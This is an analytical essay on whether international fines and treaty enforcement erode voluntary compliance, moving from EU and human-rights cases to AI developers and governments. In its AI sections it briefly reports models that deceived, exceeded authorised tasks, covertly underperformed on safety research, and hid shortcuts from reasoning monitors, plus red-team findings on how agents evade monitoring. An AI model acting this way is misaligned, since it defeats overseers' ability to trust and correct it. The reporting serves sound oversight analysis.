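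But the fine can't have made Orbán's government much less committed to EU asylum law. The government had already ignored the first judgment for three and a half years when it was fined in June 2024, and the judges found that it was deliberately avoiding the rules. It continued to do so after the fine. The case is good evidence that a large penalty can fail to deter, but it doesn't help show that penalties weaken commitment.

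Policy began to change after Orbán lost power in 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, also opposes taking in illegal migrants, and in July he asked for a refund of the fine, according to Euronews' *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU* (2026). The EU and Hungary then looked for a way to end the fine. Two temporary laws expire at the end of 2026, one declaring a crisis caused by mass migration and one making asylum seekers register first at a Hungarian embassy abroad. Letting them lapse might achieve this without softening border policy, though experts consulted for Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) doubted that it would satisfy the Court.

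On 2 December 2026 Márton Hajdu, a member of parliament from Magyar's party, said that a deal was close. Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026) adds that Magyar still wants strict border controls and that Brussels insists on full compliance with the Court's rulings. The government seems confident. Its 2027 budget contains no money for the fine, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Венгрия приближается к отмене миграционного штрафа ЕС* (2026).

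If the deal goes through, the fine will deserve part of the credit, because it gave a new government a reason to deal with the matter in its first year. The change would be of the kind penalties are best at producing, because judges can verify that a law has been repealed by reading the statute book. It is much harder for them to see from Luxembourg how border guards treat families at the fence. The EU's rules also moved towards Hungary's when much stricter EU migration laws took effect in June 2026, so some of the improvement in compliance may come from an easier standard, as George Downs and his colleagues would expect.

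Poland responded more to a similar fine. In October 2021 the Court ordered it to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber for judges. The Polish parliament replaced the chamber with another body in 2022, and in April 2023 the Court halved the fine because Poland had partly complied. In total, the penalty cost Poland more than €500 million. Here too the government changed the thing that the Court could check, and critics said the new body had some of the old one's faults.

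### After the reward has been paid

The strongest evidence against crowding out in states concerns a large reward, membership in the European Union. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004. To get in, they had to adopt the whole body of EU law, and the Union checked their progress for years. Once they joined, the Union could no longer withhold membership, and its remaining sanctions were far weaker. The new members were then in much the same position as Edward Deci's students after he stopped paying them.

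Ulrich Sedelmeier's *After conditionality* (2008) tested the prediction that compliance would get worse after countries joined the EU. In their first four years of membership, virtually all the new members had fewer infringements of EU law than virtually all the old ones. Sedelmeier (2009) names the Czech Republic and Poland as the exceptions, which puts Hungary among the good performers.

One explanation is practical. *Compliance after conditionality* points out that the candidates had created special offices to put EU legislation into effect, and that these kept working after accession even where the rest of the public administration was weak. The other explanation is that years of conditions taught officials to see obeying EU rules as what a good member does. That would be crowding in, or at least acculturation that began as a bargain. The enlargement of the 1980s supports the idea that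 the conditions mattered. Greece, Spain and Portugal joined without such thorough preparation, and non-compliance rose substantially. The Union was different then, though, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Infringement figures mostly record what the Commission notices and chooses to pursue, and it most easily notices when a country hasn't written a directive into national law. In *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2008), Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib studied EU labour directives in four of the new member states. They found that governments often passed the required laws and then failed to enforce them, a pattern they called a "world of dead letters". Weak courts and labour inspectorates would explain this equally well as weak commitment. Whatever the cause, states' compliance record is excellent for conduct that can be verified and much less so for other conduct.

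Good behaviour did not last everywhere. *Enlargement and the rise of endless conditionality*, on the political science blog The Loop, refers to the backsliding in Hungary and Poland over the past decade. This could be a delayed loss of commitment from crowding out, which a four-year study would miss, but a local cause is more likely than a general effect of conditional rewards. The loss appears in two countries out of eight, after new governments had come to power with programmes of their own. The worst backsliding also concerned judges, the press and the rule of law. Candidates had to satisfy the Union about these before joining, but there was little detailed EU law through which it could enforce them afterwards.

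### Tests for harm from outside pressure

Human rights scholars have looked for damage from international pressure more systematically than anyone else. In *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020) sort the alleged damage into types. Backlash is a broad, angry public reaction, as when foreign pressure for women's rights strengthens conservative opponents. A trade-off occurs when effort spent on one right takes money or attention from something else of value. Counteraction occurs when a government improves the conduct that outsiders are watching but makes up for it with abuses they don't watch or can't easily see.

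Counteraction occurs when a government under pressure over one abuse still wants to silence its critics and turns to a less visible way of doing so, much as a teacher may drop creative thinking when only test scores count. The usual evidence is that the abuse under scrutiny falls after an intervention while another rises. Strezhnev and colleagues show why this pattern isn't enough to establish counteraction.

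Suppose that after ratifying a treaty, countries hold on average 100 fewer political prisoners each, while 20 more people disappear. If the treaty affected disappearances only by emptying the prisons, then every five prisoners a government gave up led to one disappearance. But the treaty might also have encouraged protests, which the security forces put down by abducting the leaders. If that accounts for 15 of the disappearances, only five remain for counteraction to explain. If it accounts for all 20, there was no counteraction at all. In symbols, with *D* for the disappearances that the treaty causes by other routes, the number of disappearances per prisoner given up is:

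(20 − *D*) / 100

Researchers can't observe *D*, so Strezhnev and colleagues propose calculating the result for every plausible value of *D* and checking whether counteraction still appears. They applied the method to two prominent findings and found weak evidence of counteraction in both. They also extend the argument of Downs and his colleagues to criticism. If states that join a treaty may have planned their good behaviour anyway, states that outsiders criticise may also have planned their bad behaviour anyway.

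Their work is a reason not to read every disappointing result as harm. It doesn't test crowding out, because it concerns treaties and criticism more than material penalties, and because counteraction is a calculated policy. A government whose officials had slowly stopped caring would not necessarily shift its abuses from one category to another.

Ann Marie Clark's *The Normative Context of Human Rights Criticism* (2013), a chapter in the same volume as Goodman and Jinks's, bears more directly on commitment. It examines what happened after UN human rights bodies criticised a government. Criticism was associated with improvement among states that had ratified the convention against torture. Outside pressure did more good where there was already a formal commitment, which is the reverse of what a simple crowding-out story predicts.

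However, ratification is a poor measure of sincerity. James Vreeland found in 2008 that among dictatorships, those with several political parties were more likely both to practise torture and to sign the convention. The treaty may have helped by giving critics at home and abroad something to quote, as the Helsinki agreement did for Charter 77. Such criticism damages a government's reputation without imposing a financial penalty. Clark's finding therefore supports combining a promise with social pressure, as the managerial school recommended, but it does not show what effect a fine would have had.

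### Early or late

If penalties do harm mainly where commitment exists, their timing in the development of a norm matters. Goodman and Jinks want researchers to study both the mix of influences that outsiders use and the order in which they use them. The five stages of the spiral model show why timing is difficult.

A government at the first stage doesn't accept the norm, so a penalty has little commitment to crowd out. In the numerical model of the careless and the careful company, the careless one responded well to a penalty for this reason. But few other governments may accept the norm either, and the penalty will look like the policy of a handful of powerful states. Leaders can present it as an insult, as Orbán did with the fine. Their opponents, who might have argued for the norm on its merits, then have to explain why they agree with foreigners who are hurting the country. The numerical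 model leaves out this resentment, so it overstates the benefit of early penalties.

In the later stages, most governments have accepted the norm, so a penalty can express a shared judgement. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, people contributed more when their own group had voted for the mild fine. Similarly, a government is less able to dismiss a rule that it and its neighbours have adopted. But many officials in these governments already follow the rule because they accept it, so a penalty has less behaviour to correct and more commitment to damage.

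No start date for a penalty avoids both problems. States also don't pass through the stages together, so a single penalty will reach some governments while they are still hostile and others when they are already doing more than the treaty asks. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, dealt with this partly by targeting its penalties. It included a ban on trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty. The ban was included from the beginning, when it could push reluctant countries to join, and it didn't threaten countries that kept the rules.

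The members of the Montreal Protocol set up a committee for parties that fall behind, and it starts by asking why. Russia reported in 1995 that it could not stop producing ozone-depleting chemicals on time. The other parties arranged for money to help convert its factories and restricted its exports in the meantime. Russian production ended a few years late. Russia had admitted the problem before the others restricted its exports, which a government expecting an automatic fine would have had less reason to do.

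## What voluntary commitment there is to lose in AI

A treaty fine can erode commitment among AI developers and governments only if they are committed to begin with. Most leading developers say they are, but a company would publish much the same promises whether it cared about safety, wanted to look respectable or hoped to head off a law.

How people at AI companies behave reveals more about their motives. People who accept a norm follow it even when doing so is expensive, nobody could find out, or their rivals don't follow it. People who respond to social pressure follow it where others can see. People who fear regulation promise the most when a law looks likely and lose interest as it becomes less likely. A large company employs all three kinds of people, so few events clearly show which motive is behind its behavior.

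### Staff who want to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Two years earlier, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to punish staff who raised concerns. The two letters made different requests, but concern has evidently spread well beyond a few dissidents.

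The 2026 letter is good evidence that a substantial group of AI staff accept the norm. Fear of regulation can't explain it, because the signatories were asking the government to get involved. Greed doesn't explain it either, since many AI staff own shares in their employers, and slower development would probably make those shares worth less. Social pressure may account for some signatures, because signing is easier once a colleague has done it. The signatories are a small minority of the industry's workforce, though, and signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to work on a model.

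The signatories also asked, as conditional cooperators would, for everyone to slow down together rather than for their own employers to stop alone.

Employees' views affect safety only if managers act on them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that pledge, and two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI.

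Managers can also ignore staff in private. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about cybersecurity and got no response. Months later, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was hacked, and OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack. The staff who raised the concerns had a kind of commitment that inspectors cannot create, and OpenAI wasted it even though no fine was involved.

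### When a model fails its tests

OpenAI also provided the clearest recent case of a company giving something up when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

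OpenAI ran those tests itself, so it could probably have released the model without outsiders learning how badly the model had done, at least for a while. A release would also have brought in money. According to The Wall Street Journal's figures, OpenAI's revenue hardly grew over the next two months.

But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. The Hugging Face breach had already brought it a lawsuit, so a model that exceeded its instructions was a legal risk as well as a moral one. News of the decision came out on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's president joined other executives at the White House to discuss AI safety. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a television interviewer on the day of that meeting that "we are pacing our progress". The sacrifice was also fairly short,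 because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Fear of liability and a wish for good publicity may explain the timing, but they don't explain why OpenAI had a standard that one of its own models could fail, so the standard is some evidence of acceptance.

Anthropic lost more when, in February 2026, it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A contract worth up to $200 million was at stake, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fear of the government would have led Anthropic to agree. Concern for its reputation may have played a part, since the refusal won it a good deal of public admiration, but the loss was more certain beforehand than the admiration.

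Developers also publish embarrassing findings about their own models. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 percent of graded items when researchers described the work as advancing AI capabilities, but about 10 percent when they described matched tasks as safety research. The company's monitoring mostly missed the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google disclosed that a training run had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

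Laws in California and the European Union require developers to publish some safety information, but it is hard to imagine a rule specific enough to have required either admission. These disclosures resemble the near misses that Danish air traffic controllers did not report until parliament protected controllers who did. Few people outside the company could know what to ask about, so disclosure depends almost entirely on whether insiders are willing to speak.

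Acceptance is a plausible motive for the disclosures, but so is the wish for credit, since AI researchers admire candour and companies compete to hire them. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an incentive takes credit away from people who were behaving well partly to earn it. A penalty could therefore damage a commitment to candour that depends on professional admiration.

### Promises and what became of them

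The industry's formal promises have a weaker record. In July 2023 seven companies made commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave before release. More companies joined later.

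Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A company might promise to test for twelve dangers, and a law might later require tests for eight of them. If lawyers decide that the law covers substantially the same issues, the company can drop the other four tests without breaking its word. Voluntary effort would then fall because of how the promise was worded, even if nobody's motives changed.

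In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score how well 16 companies had kept their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

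Those zeros may reflect secrecy as well as neglect, because a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Even so, the average of near half combines some developers that did most of what they promised with others that did very little. That wide gap matters for a treaty because a fine should harm the first group more than the second.

Several companies also wrote safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. They have since made these frameworks stricter in some ways and looser in others. Google DeepMind expanded its framework in 2025 to cover more dangers, including models that manipulate people or resist being shut down. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such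 change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic made the most important retreat. Its framework of September 2023 committed it to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities. In February 2026, the month it defied the Pentagon, it replaced that pledge with a list of things it would do whatever its rivals did and a list of things it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the imprecise science of judging when a model has become dangerous. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

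The timing fits fairly well with the explanation that companies made promises because they feared regulation. They made the first ones when American legislation looked likely, and loosened them after President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. Another explanation is that the promises initially required little. A pledge to pause at a dangerous level of capability doesn't constrain a company while its models are far below that level, and by 2026 they no longer were. If so, the industry's compliance in 2023 reveals little about its commitment, just as Downs and colleagues' school board member learned little by counting mistakes without asking how hard the music was.

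Anthropic's reports have at least let outsiders criticise its safety claims. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

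Anthropic left out its worst examples, perhaps to look good, though it may have had security reasons. But it showed those examples to METR, a critic that was free to publish, which a company that cared only about appearances would not have done. The review mostly shows that Anthropic's methods fall short of the problem, which can be true even if its staff are sincere. A fine would not by itself improve those methods, and it might make the company show METR less next time.

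OpenAI let two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in how it monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is among the best evidence of acceptance because the company invited the scrutiny and then changed something the public can't see.

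### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 the industry made new promises at the White House in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. NPR lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor check whether the controls work, and to set up a committee of directors to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. According to Duball, the controls are meant to monitor models' capabilities and alignment and to stop the models from hacking into computer systems. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers,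 including internal monitoring. The signatories also acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

Nobody announced a penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", which nearly defines the commitment that a fine might crowd out. But Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him then giving a material reason to keep it: if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake". He also predicted that the companies would police each other. That will be difficult if each company's auditors report only to its own directors, because rivals may never learn what the auditors found. In Short and Toffel's study of American factories, companies were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were also watching their competitors.

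Most commentators wanted the accord to go further. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, objected that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework a positive step in many ways but said it leaves questions unanswered. All three wrote within two weeks of the signing, so they were judging the accord's design and could not know whether the companies would keep their word.

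The accord is weak evidence of commitment. NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the executives signed "as calls mount" for tighter guardrails, and they did so with the president and their rivals present. Social pressure and a wish to avoid stricter rules would be enough to explain why they signed. *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, suggests that developers may come to see self-regulation as "the lesser of two evils".

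Some companies have nevertheless asked for more oversight than the accord gives them. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) set out Google's proposal for an industry-backed body under federal supervision, which would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose the second stage, but one that expected regulation anyway might do so to shape it.

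### Whether money got there first

A treaty fine would add to material incentives that are already very large. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year. If a better model raised that by a tenth, delaying its release would cost about $96 million a week, or more than $400 million for an extra month of testing.

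Crowding-out theory covers rewards as well as fines, and most of the experiments used rewards, so commercial success could already have crowded out the commitment that critics fear a treaty would weaken. Managers who discuss a launch date in terms of revenue per week have switched to treating it as a business decision, as Tenbrunsel and Messick's participants did with pollution. Rivals who cut corners discourage conditional cooperators. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), each company sets its own thresholds, and competition makes holding back alone a strategic liability. Commercial pressure also changes who works at a company. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

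If all this has already happened, a fine would have less commitment to damage. The loss caused by having any material incentive at all, which does the most harm at low penalties in the numerical model, would already have occurred. A fine might even help by making carelessness more expensive.

The argument is only partly right, because commercial incentives push against safety work and fines push towards it. An engineer who delays a launch to investigate a strange result loses money for her company and perhaps for herself, so she and her colleagues can be sure she did it for safety. Once there is a fine for skipping the investigation, she also has a financial reason to investigate, and her motive is less clear. A fine may therefore cause overjustification in a company where the profit motive has not.

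A commitment that is too expensive to keep can also look like one that has disappeared. If Anthropic's managers had stopped caring about a pause, they would have had no reason to keep asking for one. Yet in September 2026 Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the idea. David Sacks, who advises Trump, described Amodei's later and more detailed plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company designs for its own benefit. The accusation gained some support in October, when Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that safety advocates found weaker than the main one. But a waiting period before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one would bind the leading developers first, including Anthropic.

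If developers want to slow down but would lose too much by doing it alone, rules that bind their rivals would let them do it. The rules would not have that effect at a company that had lost its commitment. Public evidence suggests that several leaders of AI companies and many of their staff do want to slow down but can't do it alone. There is much less evidence about managers who have never spoken about the subject, some of whom decide which tests to run.

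### Governments

Voluntary restraint by a government would mean giving up something it could do itself. The United States did this in April 2022, when it announced that it would stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, without demanding that Russia or China stop first. More than 30 other countries later made the same pledge. The United States gave up little, since it had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite.

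No leading AI power has done anything comparable with AI development. The nearest case is a narrower one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is worth having, but neither government seems to have wanted to let AI make those decisions, so it is weak evidence of what either would do if restraint put it at a disadvantage.

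American policy has since moved away from self-restraint. On the day of the White House accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He and Xi had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he told reporters that he had not wanted to do much with China because the United States was ahead: "Why would I want to do anything?" In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks, but restraining a company is no evidence that the government would restrain itself.

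On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The proposal could lead governments to adopt the norm through acculturation, much as the wish not to be an outlier moved Britain in 1948. It is weaker evidence that Britain accepts the norm at some sacrifice, because most of the companies it would affect are American or Chinese, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

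Many other governments are at a similar stage. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, reports that 170 countries met in Geneva in July and found some common ground on governing AI. She and her co-lead, a Costa Rican minister, want independent tests of new systems before release. Most of those countries have no advanced AI developers, so agreeing requires little of them.

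The firmest commitment inside governments probably belongs to officials who are rarely named in the news. Britain set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and in December 2026 the institute published evidence that these models are becoming harder to oversee. It has been able to find problems partly because companies give it access to models before release, although no British law requires them to.

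## Would treaty enforcement erode AI safety culture?

No AI treaty with penalties is in force, so this section can only examine proposals. Three texts cover most of the range of enforcement measures, from a power to pause a model's development to prison sentences and attacks on data centres.

### What heavy enforcement would mean

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose the mildest version, a "conditional" treaty for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would test each such model during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the company's government would have to make the company stop developing it. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management, including whether it had a safety culture. The provisions contain no scale of fines, and each government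 would be responsible for enforcing the rules on its own companies.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards AI that outperforms humans at every mental task. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Some near-frontier models of 2025 needed a few times more than that. Governments would move almost all AI chips into monitored facilities and punish researchers who did prohibited work severely enough to deter them. A government that broke the agreement could face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. As a last resort, other governments could sabotage its data centres or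 destroy them by military force.

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements of the same kind. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. These are the heaviest penalties for people and companies in any of these texts.

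### Which penalties could become a price

A penalty works like a price if the offender can pay it and keep what the offence gained. These are the main tools, including those in laws that already exist:

| Tool | Where it appears | Could the offender treat it as a price? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | California and EU law | Yes, if it is smaller than the gain from the breach |
| Sanctions or lost markets | MIRI's draft | Yes, for a government that wants the banned technology badly enough |
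| Loss of chips | MIRI's draft | Hardly, because the offender needs the chips to go on |
| Forced pause or withdrawal | The conditional treaty, the EU's AI Act | Only if it is short |
| Prison or dissolution | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No |

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability, which is the situation crowding-out theory warns about. The fine is small, at most $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly OpenAI's current level, takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes.

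The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission from August 2026 to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

Even that may not deter violations. By the earlier estimate, skipping a month of testing could gain such a company more than $400 million, and a guaranteed fine of $1 million would barely reduce that gain. The European maximum would deter a purely selfish company only if it had more than about a 28 percent chance of paying the full amount. Lawsuits and bad publicity would also hurt a company that got caught, but they would do so without the treaty too.

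Forced withdrawal is harder for a company to treat as a business expense than a fine, because the company loses the product it broke the rule to sell. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, no payment would have kept them on the market. A company can't treat prison as an expense either, because it can't serve an employee's sentence. But the threat of prison falls on the engineers and managers whose commitment is at stake, while a fine mostly costs shareholders money.

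### Where the losses would fall

If managers did come to treat a fine as a fee for breaking the rules, they would do so when weighing a launch date against a legal risk. They could lose their reluctance to release a model that their own staff think is unready, the kind of judgement that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A large enough fine would at least ensure that companies run the tests inspectors can verify. Small fines for missing tests would not ensure even that, and would put at risk the safety work that inspectors can't easily see.

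A penalty can also suggest that cheating is common, which can discourage those who cooperate only as long as others do. Rival AI companies and governments could lose their willingness to hold back for this reason. The effect is probably weak, because they already distrust each other. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and in experiments by Mulder and colleagues, a sanction did the most harm where trust had been high. The conduct at issue, such as the size of a training run, is also easier to verify than most, so a penalty is more likely to reassure rivals than to alarm them.

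A more serious worry is that companies would get less credit for publishing embarrassing findings about their models if reporting were compulsory. Professional admiration is probably one reason they publish them now. An inspector can verify that a report exists, but usually can't tell whether it leaves out the worst finding. The loss of credit should be smallest where the requirement is a modest minimum that everyone can see.

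Staff, especially new recruits, might lose track of why they do safety work. An engineer who joins after a treaty takes effect may learn safety as a list of things the inspectors want, and never form the habit of investigating odd results that aren't on the list. Colleagues might not notice for years that the habit was missing, and outsiders could not verify it.

Resentment of control could affect both staff and governments. In MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to do now-restricted work, monitor where they are employed, and place auditors in some organisations. A researcher who supports the halt might still resent this, and answer questions without volunteering anything. Resentment among leaders is easier to foresee. In the week Sanders and Casar published their bill, Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control"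 AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A government that joined in that spirit would probably do little beyond what inspectors could see. But if its leader had never accepted the norm, the treaty would not be weakening an existing commitment.

These are inferences from day-care centres, laboratories and other industries. Nobody seems to have measured how AI developers' motives respond to a penalty.

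### When a safety report becomes evidence

Enforcement is more likely to damage candour than any other safety commitment. AI companies know far more about their models than any regulator does, and much of what outsiders have learned came from the companies' own reports. If those reports become evidence against the companies, their lawyers will advise them to publish less. This would happen even if employees cared about safety as much as before. Danish air traffic controllers likewise hid near misses although they still cared about safety.

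An American investigation is already testing whether enforcement erodes safety culture. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies amid scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, Axios). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, covering incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Such demands help the government gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify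 in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a company's public statements can be used against it. If Anthropic publishes a report calling a risk low, and its internal messages show that some staff disagreed, a lawyer can argue that the report misled the public. A company that publishes nothing about the risk has made no claim that its messages could contradict. The companies that disclose the most therefore have the most to worry about from the inquiry, whatever the FTC intends.

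Independent evaluators face a similar problem. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry includes METR as well as the companies it evaluates. If a company expects the government to obtain an evaluator's notes, it has a reason to hold back the kind of unpublished examples that Anthropic showed METR.

So far there is little sign that the inquiry has silenced anyone. On 4 November, three weeks after the subpoenas, OpenAI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra had quietly done worse work on safety research, an awkward announcement for a company under investigation. But the study was probably well advanced before the subpoenas arrived, and a finding about a model's behaviour in tests carries less legal risk than an account of harm to customers. The incidents that prompted the inquiry had also stayed secret before it began, so voluntary disclosure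 was already incomplete.

SB 53 creates the same tension on a smaller scale. Companies must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the law firm ZwillGen warns developers that misleading statements may now bring civil liability. A company that promises ten specific safeguards has many more ways to violate its framework than one that promises to "take appropriate measures." *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on putting the law into practice, lists how much detail the frameworks must contain among the questions still to be answered. Unless the state requires detail, careful companies have a legal reason to make their frameworks vaguer.

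Incident reports have more protection, but not against prosecutors. Large developers must report a serious incident within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials may share them with other state agencies and the federal government. This keeps the reports from journalists and rivals but not from the FTC. A selfish company would conceal an incident, since concealment risks the usual fine of up to $1 million, while reporting may invite a lawsuit, a subpoena and a fall in its share price.

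This matters because the law's main purpose is to produce information. Carnegie's report calls the approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. The report predicts that serious incidents will become more frequent and says California will have to ensure that the government learns enough about them. If the companies that disclose the most also suffer the most, officials will keep receiving reassuring documents and may draw the wrong conclusions about the technology.

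Removing the legal danger would not be enough. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that disclosure restrains conduct only when combined with enforcement and performance standards, and notes that financial disclosure rules did not prevent the 2008 crash. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both points are fair. A regulator that can investigate for itself depends less on confessions, and companies have less to gain by staying silent.

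### The case for binding everyone

Supporters of enforcement can reply that the existing commitment to safety isn't working. Several leading developers say they would slow down if their rivals did, but none has slowed down much alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that rules may need enforcement because even well-meaning companies have a competitive reason to neglect safety. States have the same problem, since one that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem and cite Elon Musk, who has suggested that he joined the race because it would happen without him. They estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

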